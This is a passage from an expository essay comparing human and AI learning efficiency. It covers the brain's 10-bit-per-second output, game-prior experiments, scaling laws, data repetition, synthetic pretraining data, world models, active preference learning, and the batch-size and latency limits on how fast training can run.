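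Faster computers can't shorten the time needed to record a robot demonstration, because each demonstration takes as long as the movement it records. According to Patel, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one.

### Ten bits a second

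The brain's slowness makes its efficiency harder to explain. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for example, hits ten keys a second, but English text is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so typing produces about 10 bits a second. Speaking, solving a Rubik's cube and memorizing digits have similar rates.

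*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that the higher figure comes from the eye. One eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that respond to colour and fine detail, and each can pass on about 270 bits a second, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits a second.

These two numbers measure different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the 10 bits include only distinctions that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key with a slightly different finger movement does not. The billion bits include every flicker of light, most of which the eye discards. According to *The restless brain*, about a million bits a second leave the retina and only 10,000 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex.

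Whether a person learns from less data than a language model therefore depends on where we count the person's data. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 380 million seconds. The comparisons here assume that Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens carried 3 bits each, which is Toby Ord's estimate for text that a model already predicts well. Counted at the cones, the 18-year-old has received about 5,600 times as much information as the model. Counted behind the retina, the person has received three or four times as much. The amount falls to about 1/30 of the model's at the visual cortex, and to about 1/30,000 at 10 bits a second.

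None of these figures measures how fast people learn. The 10 bits describe what a person selects and acts on from moment to moment, and the brain may adjust many connections for each of those choices, or very few. The estimate is relevant to learning facts by heart, since memorizing was one of the activities used to make it. It also suggests that a better connection to a computer would do little to speed up human learning. Zheng and Meister suggested, half jokingly, that a person who communicates through a brain implant with a huge number of channels may end up about as fast as someone on the telephone.

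### A simple game without the usual clues

People usually bring prior knowledge to a new task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps by removing the clues that let players use it. They built a small game in which a figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink blob. Nobody told the players the goal. Each version of the game looked different but had the same layout and shortest solution. A new group of 120 players tried each version.

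| What changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulled sideways | about 3 minutes |
| The arrow keys worked in reverse | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Textures like those of platforms and ladders filled the empty space | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
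| As with the textures, but no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hid the plain coloured objects | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual clues about objects disappeared | 20 minutes |

Knowing that spikes hurt and keys open doors saved players a few minutes. More general assumptions mattered more, above all that objects that stand out are worth visiting and that objects that look alike behave alike. Without any of these clues, players died 40 times on average instead of three and moved around almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the level. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the slower players were the ones who quit, the true average completion time is above 20 minutes.

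The original game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a program on a simpler one. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish it, and 6,500 when new textures removed familiar clues. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million either way. It learned more slowly only in a version where similar things no longer looked alike, because its network is built to treat similar patches of an image as similar things.

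People were at first about 1,300 times more efficient than the program, and still about 600 times more efficient after the textures were changed. The remaining difference may not be due to a better learning method, because even in the harshest of these versions players knew that things fall, that arrow keys move the figure and that games have a goal. To test the limits of human ability, Dubey and colleagues also made an even harder version with gravity reversed and the keys scrambled. They found it extremely hard to finish themselves, although they had played a previous version hundreds of times. The experiment shows that prior knowledge accounts for a large part of human speed, but nobody can remove all of a person's prior knowledge to measure how fast they would learn without it.

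Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All the human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning inside a conversation

Trained language models also have prior knowledge. A good model can often continue writing in an invented notation after seeing two or three examples, and it can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters.

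The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. One of the simplest circuits that training produces, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned a Mrs Okonkwo once, the model can predict "Okonkwo" after the second "Mrs", even if the name never appeared in its training data. Larger models do something similar with abstract patterns, so a few solved problems of one type can lead them to use the same method on the next.

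Models have to learn this ability from a great deal of text. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models by showing them a few examples, but found that 100 million words of training were too few for reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which induction heads formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Toddlers can learn new words from a handful of examples, but a model needs more language than anyone hears in a lifetime before it can learn from so few.

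The best-known test of learning from few examples is ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Leading models have improved greatly on such puzzles in the past two years, and they now need much closer to the number of examples that people need. However, this comparison leaves out earlier learning. The rules involve objects, symmetry and containment, which people know from a lifetime of seeing, and a model that has trained on many similar puzzles also has a head start.

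A model also loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends, and the next one starts from the same parameters. As a result, it usually doesn't improve with experience the way a new employee does. Developers get around this by letting a model save notes and read them later. This works well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills, just as notes alone don't teach a person to drive. Researchers are still working on systems that can turn everyday experience into lasting changes to their parameters without losing older abilities.

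### What evolution can pass on

One popular explanation for people's prior knowledge is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining. Patel objects that the genome is too small, at 3 gigabytes against terabytes for a large model. The genome is even smaller than he says, because each of its 3 billion base pairs is one of four possibilities and so needs only two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* puts the range of strengths of each at about 5 bits. Storing all these strengths would take about 60 terabytes, roughly 80,000 times what the genome can hold.

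Evolution therefore can't have passed on a finished network. But a method of learning takes far less space than what it learns. A program that trains a neural network can fit into a few hundred lines, and Patel agrees that evolution probably found good learning rules and good goals for learning. Goals can make a great difference. In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, a standard reinforcement learning program came nowhere near finishing the simpler game in 10 million steps, because the only reward was at the end. The program that finished it in about 4 million steps had built-in curiosity, an extra reward for reaching situations that it predicted badly. Hunger, pain and interest in faces may guide children in a similar way without needing much DNA.

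Babies also seem to have the most useful assumptions first. Dubey and colleagues cite studies in which infants as young as two months expect objects to move as connected wholes. Infants group things by similarity by three to five months, but they can recognize individual objects quickly and accurately only at about 18 to 24 months. This sequence roughly matches the order of importance in the game. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum contrasts AI systems that "start very dumb and become very smart" with people, who start out intelligent about simple things and build on that.

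Another answer is that children get far more data than a count of words suggests, because they see, hear and feel the world all day. Patel replies that people who are born blind or deaf miss most of this and are just as intelligent. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens. A signed conversation contains as much language as a spoken one, though, so the difference may be smaller than he thinks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the raw data from the senses. Yet he says people who are both deaf and blind are about as capable as others, except at tasks that directly require the missing senses.

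This is good evidence against explaining human intelligence by the quantity of sensory data alone. It doesn't show that people can do without sensory experience, because a blind child still touches things, moves around and finds out what happens. Most of the data that blind people miss may be redundant. A room looks almost the same from one second to the next, and a child can learn that a cup falls when pushed by hearing or feeling it fall.

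### Is a better algorithm missing?

Trained models still need many examples of each new skill, and neither the genome nor the senses explain why, because by that stage a model already knows far more than any person. Patel reports that AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write sample answers and marking schemes for each skill they want to add, even the formatting of Word documents. An educated person can learn a new programming language with far fewer teachers. In reinforcement learning, a model may also attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook exercise once or twice.

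In-context learning weakens this point somewhat, because a model can often use a new programming tool after reading about it. The companies want a model to do such work reliably for millions of customers, which is more than they would ask of a student after two exercises. They have also had little reason to use fewer examples, since, as Patel himself says, a company can train a skill once and then use it in billions of conversations. Companies therefore use more examples than their models need, but there are no good estimates of how many more.

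Byrnes thinks that the gap is real and that current AI lacks an algorithm the brain has. He accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with a fleet's millions of miles, since the teenager also has a life's experience. A fairer comparison, he proposes, would give any existing general learning method the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then 30 hours in a car. If this produced a competent driver, he argues, somebody would have done it already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

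His opponents reply that the comparison leaves out practical obstacles, such as the size of the computer in the car. One of them gave a greatly enlarged version of an existing method about a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. They attribute most of the gap to comparing experienced people with untrained networks, and much of the rest to the brain's greater size and people's ability to practise in their imagination. They agree that some ideas are missing, but expect them to resemble existing ones.

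The evidence so far fits both readings. Dubey and colleagues showed that people are much slower without their usual clues, as the opponents would expect, but still stay well ahead of the program. BabyLM models learn grammar from as many words as a child hears, but only with far more repetition, and models trained on babies' videos learn almost nothing about what words refer to. Lin and colleagues have turned their study into a public contest that comes close to the test Byrnes describes. Entrants may use only the 863 hours of video, so any large improvement would have to come from a better learning method.

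The disagreement affects how much faster hardware would help. Byrnes guesses, mainly from his view of what the brain computes, that a single gaming graphics chip could train a human-level mind from scratch with the right algorithm. If he is right, chips are already fast enough, and a new algorithm could cut the number of examples needed without better hardware. His opponents expect that most ways of learning from fewer examples will need more computing for each one, so faster chips would help close the gap between machines and people. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees the gap as a sign that human-level AI is not close, because nobody knows how to close it. Byrnes sees no contradiction between this and his own view, since an algorithm that nobody has found could be found next year or much later.

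## Using more computing to learn from less data

Faster hardware can do more than run the same learning process sooner, because more computing can reduce the number of real examples a learner needs. In experiments on text, the reductions so far are mostly two- to fourfold. They can be much larger in games, where a program can build its own simulator and practise in it, and in tasks where the learner can choose its questions. But no method tested so far comes close to closing the gap between people and language models, which was at least 27,000-fold for Qwen 3.

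### Bigger models

A larger model learns more from each token. To find out how much more, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they fitted a formula to the results:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the measurements.

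As a test, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times as large that was trained with the same compute on much less text. Researchers now call the equation the Chinchilla formula.

Extra parameters shrink only the second term, so the amount of text they can save depends on how large that term was to begin with. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. On a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger therefore has to make do with about 1% less text. At the best split, a small shift in either direction gains as much from one term as it loses from the other, which happens when

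**α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β**

The size penalty is then β/α times the text penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its text penalty could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returned to its old value. Since the text penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the infinite model could reach the old loss with less text, by a factor of

**(1 + β/α)^(1/β)**

With the 2022 values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data and got constants that lower the factor to about 7. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the original team's fitting program had problems and that the published constants were rounded too heavily. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis fitted the formula to a new set of models,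 and their constants give 8.5 again.

Most of the saving in text comes from the first tenfold increase in model size. With the 2022 constants, a model ten times larger needs 3.7 times less text, and one a hundred times larger needs six times less. Training the largest model takes about 17 times as much compute as training the original, even though it uses less text.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel used the formula to answer people who expect larger models to catch up with the brain. He estimated that the largest current models have about 5 trillion parameters and the brain has 100 trillion connections. If one connection counts as one parameter, a model the size of the brain would need only about 4.5 times less text than today's largest models. Patel estimated that even an infinitely large model would need only about 10 times less, whereas people learn from thousands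 to millions of times less data. He concluded that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", meaning that no model of the present kind would learn as efficiently as people, whatever its size.

The factor of 8.5 applies to models that split their compute optimally between parameters and data. Companies often train smaller models on far more text than this split calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. These models have a large size penalty, so adding parameters would save more data. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the 2022 constants give a saving of about 55-fold, which is still far too little to explain how people learn from so little data.

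A more serious objection is that Patel applied the formula far outside the conditions of the original experiments. The models in those experiments read each text only once. An adult brain has about 500,000 connections for every token of language the person has encountered, and nobody has trained a language model with a ratio of parameters to tokens close to that. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further a model's compute exceeds that of the models used to fit it.

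Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested the formula where text is scarce. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on repeated passes through 100 to 400 million tokens. The formula treats size and text separately, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In the experiments, larger models gained more from extra text, which means that extra size helped less when there was little text. The formula is therefore a poor guide to a network with the brain's proportions, but this particular error overstates the benefit of size.

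### Reading the same text again

A model can also train on the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that about four passes work almost as well as new text, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). Further passes brought useful gains up to about 16, and none after 40.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more directly. For each model trained on the same text several times, they calculated how much new text would have given the same loss in a single pass. A token on the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models with 300.

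Repeating text eventually does harm because the model starts to memorize its accidental details. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predicted the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters that makes about five passes over the text. Using more compute for either a larger model or more passes raised the predicted loss. Models also did worse when they repeated one portion of the text many times before moving on to the next.

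Qin and colleagues also found a ceiling. Their fitted formula implies that, for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, rereading can make the text worth at most about five times as much new text. The two studies disagree on whether having more text per parameter increases or decreases the benefit of repetition. Chai and Xiong suspect they disagree because Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a token from a fitted formula instead of reading it off measured results.

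These ceilings depend partly on how the model is trained. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a model can learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. Under the usual recipe, models stopped improving when they grew too large or made too many passes over the text. Larger models kept improving when the researchers made weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so only patterns that the text keeps reinforcing survive. The largest model they trained, with 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the usual recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. They estimated that an infinitely large model would raise this only to 2.29 times.

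Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped more, perhaps because each model learns different patterns. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues extrapolated that infinitely many infinitely large models would raise this factor to 5.17. They also trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, which kept 83% of the benefit, so most of the extra compute is needed only during training.

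All this uses an enormous amount of compute. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would match 200 million tokens with a model of just 10 million parameters. Training five models of 1.4 billion parameters for 16 passes each takes about 11,000 times as much compute as giving that small model a single pass. (The usual recipe in the comparison also had large models and repeated text, so the saving over a single cheap pass is greater than 3.75-fold.)

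Kim and colleagues reported a much larger saving in data when they gave an existing model further training on mathematics. Their methods got better results from 4 billion tokens than the standard settings did from 73 billion. But part of that saving came from correcting a poor choice of batch size, not from the extra computing. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%, compared with 39.2% for the full 73 billion tokens at the standard settings.

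### Text a model writes for itself

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, had a model write additional training text. They searched the model's existing training text for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and its code, and trained the model to write the second document after reading the first. They then gave it documents from the collection, had it write a new companion for each, and trained a fresh model on the old and new text together.

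The companions were more than paraphrases. The model used one customer's review of San Diego coffee houses to write an essay on espresso machines and, separately, an enthusiastic guide to the city's cafés. Its top pick in the guide was a café whose espresso the reviewer had criticized.

In the smaller experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters had 10 billion unique tokens and enough compute to train on 200 billion. Adding the synthetic text raised its average score on question-answering tests by 2.3 percentage points over repeating the original text 20 times. Using 20 times as much unique text instead raised the score by 5.5 points, so the method achieved 42% of that improvement. The share was 48% in a larger experiment, and up to about 60% in a set of runs that also included a model with 6 billion parameters.

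These percentages probably overstate the saving. If reading the same text four times is nearly as good as reading new text, then 50 billion unique tokens, read four times, would probably have worked nearly as well as 200 billion unique tokens. In that case, the synthetic text in the smaller experiment was worth less than a fivefold increase in data.

This improvement is consistent with information theory. Processing a text cannot add information about the world, but the original collection already contained the connections between related documents, and ordinary pretraining, which treats each document separately, made poor use of them. Writing new documents can also introduce mistakes. In the smaller experiment, about 15% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of the real ones.

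In later work, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) rewrote each web document 32 times, which improved training as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting passages of reasoning between parts of the original document increased the figure to 1.80. However, the added text came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained on trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues argue that the gains don't come only from the Llama model's earlier training, but their experiment can't show how much of the gain does. Yang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training the model that generated the synthetic text on the same text as the final model.

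### Would a much larger network learn differently?

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, proposes that people learn efficiently because the brain is far larger than its data requires and because of how it learns. In this account, the brain makes very large adjustments, performs badly for years and forgets most of what it encounters, but eventually settles on solutions that apply widely, whereas language models make small, careful adjustments and memorize a great deal. Gwern suggests this might also explain why adults remember so little of early childhood.

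The idea builds on an effect called double descent. As a network grows, its errors on new examples often fall at first, then rise around the size at which it can barely memorize its training data. In some experiments, they fall again as the network keeps growing. Gwern would test the idea by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection. The size of the adjustments made to the model at each step would be repeatedly raised and lowered. Early tests could use less computing by training on arithmetic or small pictures.

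In *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, Fraij and Dauncey (2025) looked for the second fall in error in language models trained on about 300,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Errors rose once the models were large enough to memorize the text, and stayed high in even larger models. This counts against one part of the proposal, but the experiment was tiny and used adjustments of ordinary size. The work on unlimited compute is more encouraging because oversized models kept improving with strong weight decay, though the estimated benefit of infinite size was only a little over twofold.

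Neither experiment tried the large adjustments central to the proposal, so it remains untested. Gwern rates it "unlikely" to be correct. If it were right, hardware would matter a great deal, because training such a network would require enough chips to hold trillions of parameters.

### Practice inside a learned simulator

In games and robotics, a program can learn to predict how its surroundings respond and then practise on its own predictions. Researchers call such a learned simulator a world model. A typical system works as follows:

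1. The program plays for a while and records what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. A network learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers that keeps the information needed for prediction.
3. The world model learns to predict the next list and the reward from the current list and the chosen action. Every recorded moment provides a correction, even if the score did not change.
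4. A second network, which chooses the actions, starts from a remembered situation and picks one. The world model predicts what happens next, the second network responds to that, and the two continue for a number of steps.
5. A third network estimates how much reward would follow from the point where the imagined trial stops. The second network becomes more likely to choose actions that led to good results.
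6. The program plays for real again, and the new recordings correct the world model where its predictions were wrong.

The fourth and fifth steps need no contact with the real game, so the program can repeat them as often as its computer allows. The robot in the first section needed 10,000 real trials of a minute each. If it could replace nine out of ten with simulated ones, the real trials would take less than 17 hours instead of nearly seven days. A faster chip would barely help the robot when every trial is real, but it would speed up the 9,000 simulated ones.

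EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, also uses its world model to plan. Before each move, it samples several actions, simulates what would follow, and uses most of its simulations on the promising ones. It then trains itself to choose the actions that scored best in this search. It reanalyzes old recordings with its improved networks, so it can learn something new from the same real experience more than once.

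Wang and colleagues tested the program on 26 Atari video games, with about two hours of real play for each. The human tester used for comparison had also practised each game for about two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 1, the program's median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. Judged by real playing time alone, it learned about as efficiently as a person, although it started without any knowledge of the world.

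The program's results varied widely around these averages. In Asterix, it scored about 62,000 points against the human's 8,500, but in Private Eye it got 100 against nearly 70,000. It beat the human in only 15 of the 26 games. Its worst results were mostly in games that require a long search before any reward appears. Imagined practice helps little in those games, because the world model has no basis for predicting a reward until the program has found one. A person can guess where to look, using the kind of prior knowledge that Dubey and colleagues removed from their game.

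Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025, learned to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft without practising in the real game. It learned a simulator of the game from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised only inside that simulator. Finding diamonds requires making a series of tools and digging deep underground, and earlier systems that learned from recordings had not managed it, even with 100 times as much data. The simulator could also learn most of what actions do when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' mouse and keyboard inputs.

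But Dreamer 4 found diamonds in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. Its 2,500 hours of recordings amount to more than a year of full-time work, far longer than a person needs to learn the same thing. The recordings also showed people who already knew how to play, so the program didn't have to discover that diamonds were worth looking for.

Language models have no general learned simulator to train in yet, and their reinforcement learning usually relies on real attempts. This often makes sense for programming, because running code takes less computing and is more reliable than having a network predict what the code would do. A learned simulator would be more useful for work where real attempts are slow or expensive, but such work is also harder to simulate.

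Steven Byrnes objects that imagined trials still count as experience. AlphaZero played some 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says that if follow-up work showed it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, he would find that interesting but would still care about the 40 million. He also does not think that people make up the difference by practising in their heads. Someone replaying a memory pays little attention to the world, so the replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

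This is a good objection to the claim that EfficientZero V2 learns as efficiently as a person. The program may need only two hours of real play, but it also trains on far more imagined play than anyone could fit into two hours. The objection matters less for learning speed, because imagined trials take only as long as the computer needs to run them. If Byrnes is right, the brain has a better learning method, but faster hardware can still make up for a worse method wherever a good simulator is possible.

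### Choosing what to learn from

Some examples teach much more than others. Suppose a learner knows an alloy's melting point to within a range of 1,000 degrees and wants to find it to the nearest degree. Each test shows only whether the alloy melts at one temperature. A learner that picks temperatures at random needs well over a thousand tests on average. A learner that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten, because each result rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

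Choosing which questions to ask helps when some are more informative than others and the learner can tell which ones, which takes computing. It doesn't help with the bent coin from the second section, because the learner can only flip it again.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to teaching a language model which answers people prefer. In the standard method, people pick the better of two answers to the same question. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. The standard method collects all the choices before training begins.

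The new method learns as the choices come in and selects which answers to ask about. For each question, a language model with 9 billion parameters writes 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then predict which answer in each pair a person would prefer, and the system asks about the pair on which their predictions differ most. For example, when the task was to label the tone of a remark about drinking water, the system gave low priority to comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." and higher priority to comparing "positive" with "Neutral", because the second choice would reveal something about the right answer.

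With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method did as well as the standard one did with 200,000. However, a larger AI model trained on real human judgements made the choices in place of people, and the same model decided which method had won. Real people are less consistent, so the saving might be smaller with them. Part of the gain came from learning continuously rather than from asking better questions. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but that figure comes from extending two fitted curves well beyond the data.

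Choosing well might also explain part of children's efficiency, as Caroline Rowland's account of toddlers suggests. Gwern is sceptical, because children's choices often look far from efficient. They will watch the same video hundreds of times. As a child, Gwern spent weeks with a first Mario game doing little but jumping into the first pit, because the sound of Mario dying was so funny.

Asking better questions can take longer, because the best next question depends on the last answer. The ten tests of the alloy have to be run one after another, whereas someone with enough furnaces could test all 1,000 temperatures at once. Asghari and colleagues' system collected choices in batches of 64, so 20,000 choices took more than 300 rounds, and each round could start only after the model had learned from the one before. The standard method needs ten times as many choices, but enough people could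 provide them all in an afternoon.

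## Steps that must come one after another

A thousand processors can finish a job a thousand times sooner only if every part of the job splits between them. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how much the remaining part matters. If a fraction p of the work runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

**1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Suppose a job takes two hours and half of the work becomes a million times faster. That half now takes less than four thousandths of a second, but the other half still takes an hour, so the whole job is only twice as fast. Even if 99.9% of the work can be divided evenly among a thousand processors, the job is only about 500 times faster.

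Amdahl's law matters for AI because individual operations have sped up little since the early 2000s. In an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after GPT-4 came out, Brian argued that most of the improvement in machine-learning hardware has come from chips that do many operations at the same time. Such chips speed up only the part of learning that can be divided into operations done simultaneously.

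### The largest useful batch

The adjustments to a neural network must be made one after another, because each one depends on the last. Extra processors can only handle more examples before each adjustment. Researchers call the examples used for a single adjustment a batch.

Each example gives a noisy hint about which way to move the parameters, and averaging over a larger batch of examples gives a more reliable direction. The benefit shrinks as the batch grows, as it does in an opinion poll, where asking a thousand voters instead of ten makes the forecast much better but asking a million instead of a hundred thousand barely improves it. Once the batch is large enough to show the right direction, more examples only confirm it, and the training program still has to move the parameters before it can work out the next direction.

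McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a simple formula for this trade-off:

**(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1**

To reach a given level of skill, a network takes S training steps and processes E examples. S approaches its minimum, Smin, when batches are enormous, and E approaches its minimum, Emin, when they are tiny. No batch size achieves both minimums. The critical batch size is Emin divided by Smin, and a network trained at that size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

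Suppose a task needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 million examples, so that the critical batch size is 1,000.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10,010 | 10 billion |

If each processor handles one example per step, training is 500 times faster with a thousand processors than with one. A million processors only double that speed, and to reach the same skill, the network then processes 500 times as many examples as with a thousand.

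McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on eight tasks. The largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for the video game Dota 2. The researchers could predict this size to within about a factor of ten by measuring how much the hints from different examples differed.

They also found that the critical size grows as the loss falls. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) explain this in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* with the same logic as the bent coin example in the second section. The closer a model's predictions are to the truth, the more examples it takes to detect the remaining difference, which is needed to determine which way to adjust the model.

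### How the limit grows

Later studies tie the critical batch size mainly to the amount of training data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. According to their fitted formula, making a model eight times larger while keeping the same amount of text raises the critical size by only about a fifth. (They set the threshold where training needs 20% more examples than the minimum, not twice as many.)

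Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that the 2018 formula fits language models well, and that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. Training on a hundred times as much text therefore allows batches about ten times larger, and requires only about ten times as many successive steps.

A smaller model can reach a given loss sooner than a larger one, even though it needs more text, because training on more text allows larger batches. In Bergsma and colleagues' experiments with large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter did better than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, while using less compute and less time.

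The critical batch size also changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two language models from different points in their training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. That size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. It followed a similar path in both models, which had 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

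Merrill and colleagues then trained a new model, starting with small batches and doubling their size twice. It needed 43% fewer steps than the original and ended with a slightly lower loss. They found that the 2018 shortcut of measuring how much the hints disagree gave a critical size several orders of magnitude too low. Developers who relied on it may have used smaller batches than they needed to.

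Newer training methods may raise the limit further. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost the same results with batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens for a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens, and only slightly worse results with batches of 2 million, at which the whole run takes about 5,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues' formula puts the critical size for this much text at about 1.2 million tokens, although the two studies define the threshold differently.

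The limit also depends on what the network has to be good at. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) studied models that predict what users will do next. The critical batch size was about 570 when measured by the loss, but only a third of that when measured by how well the model put the best predictions at the top of a list. Very small batches also often do worse than the 2018 formula predicts. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a three-term formula that allows the best batch size to be larger than one.

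### Waiting for signals

A minimum number of steps limits the speed of training because each step also takes a minimum amount of time. Signals take time to travel between chips, and a network's layers have to work in order, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to find the adjustments. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that each multiplication in this sequence takes at least 9 microseconds. About half of that is the shortest time in which they could get a chip to do any multiplication, and the rest allows for communication.

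They assumed 100 layers with two multiplications in each direction, or 400 in all. A training step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips share the work. This gives a run of fixed length a largest possible size:

1. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds.
2. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can read nearly 9 quadrillion tokens.
3. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model with about 440 trillion parameters.
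4. Training such a model takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Long before that, chips would start to sit idle much of the time, because moving data would take longer than computing with it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected this to become a serious problem at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the size of the largest training run in 2024. At the growth rate of the time, they expected developers to reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years and the absolute limit in about seven.

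The absolute limit grows with the square of the batch size, because a larger batch lets the model train on more text, and more text calls for a larger model. The limit is also inversely proportional to the square of the delay, so a tenfold shorter delay would allow a run a hundred times larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought engineers could shorten the delay by about tenfold at most without a fundamentally new technology.

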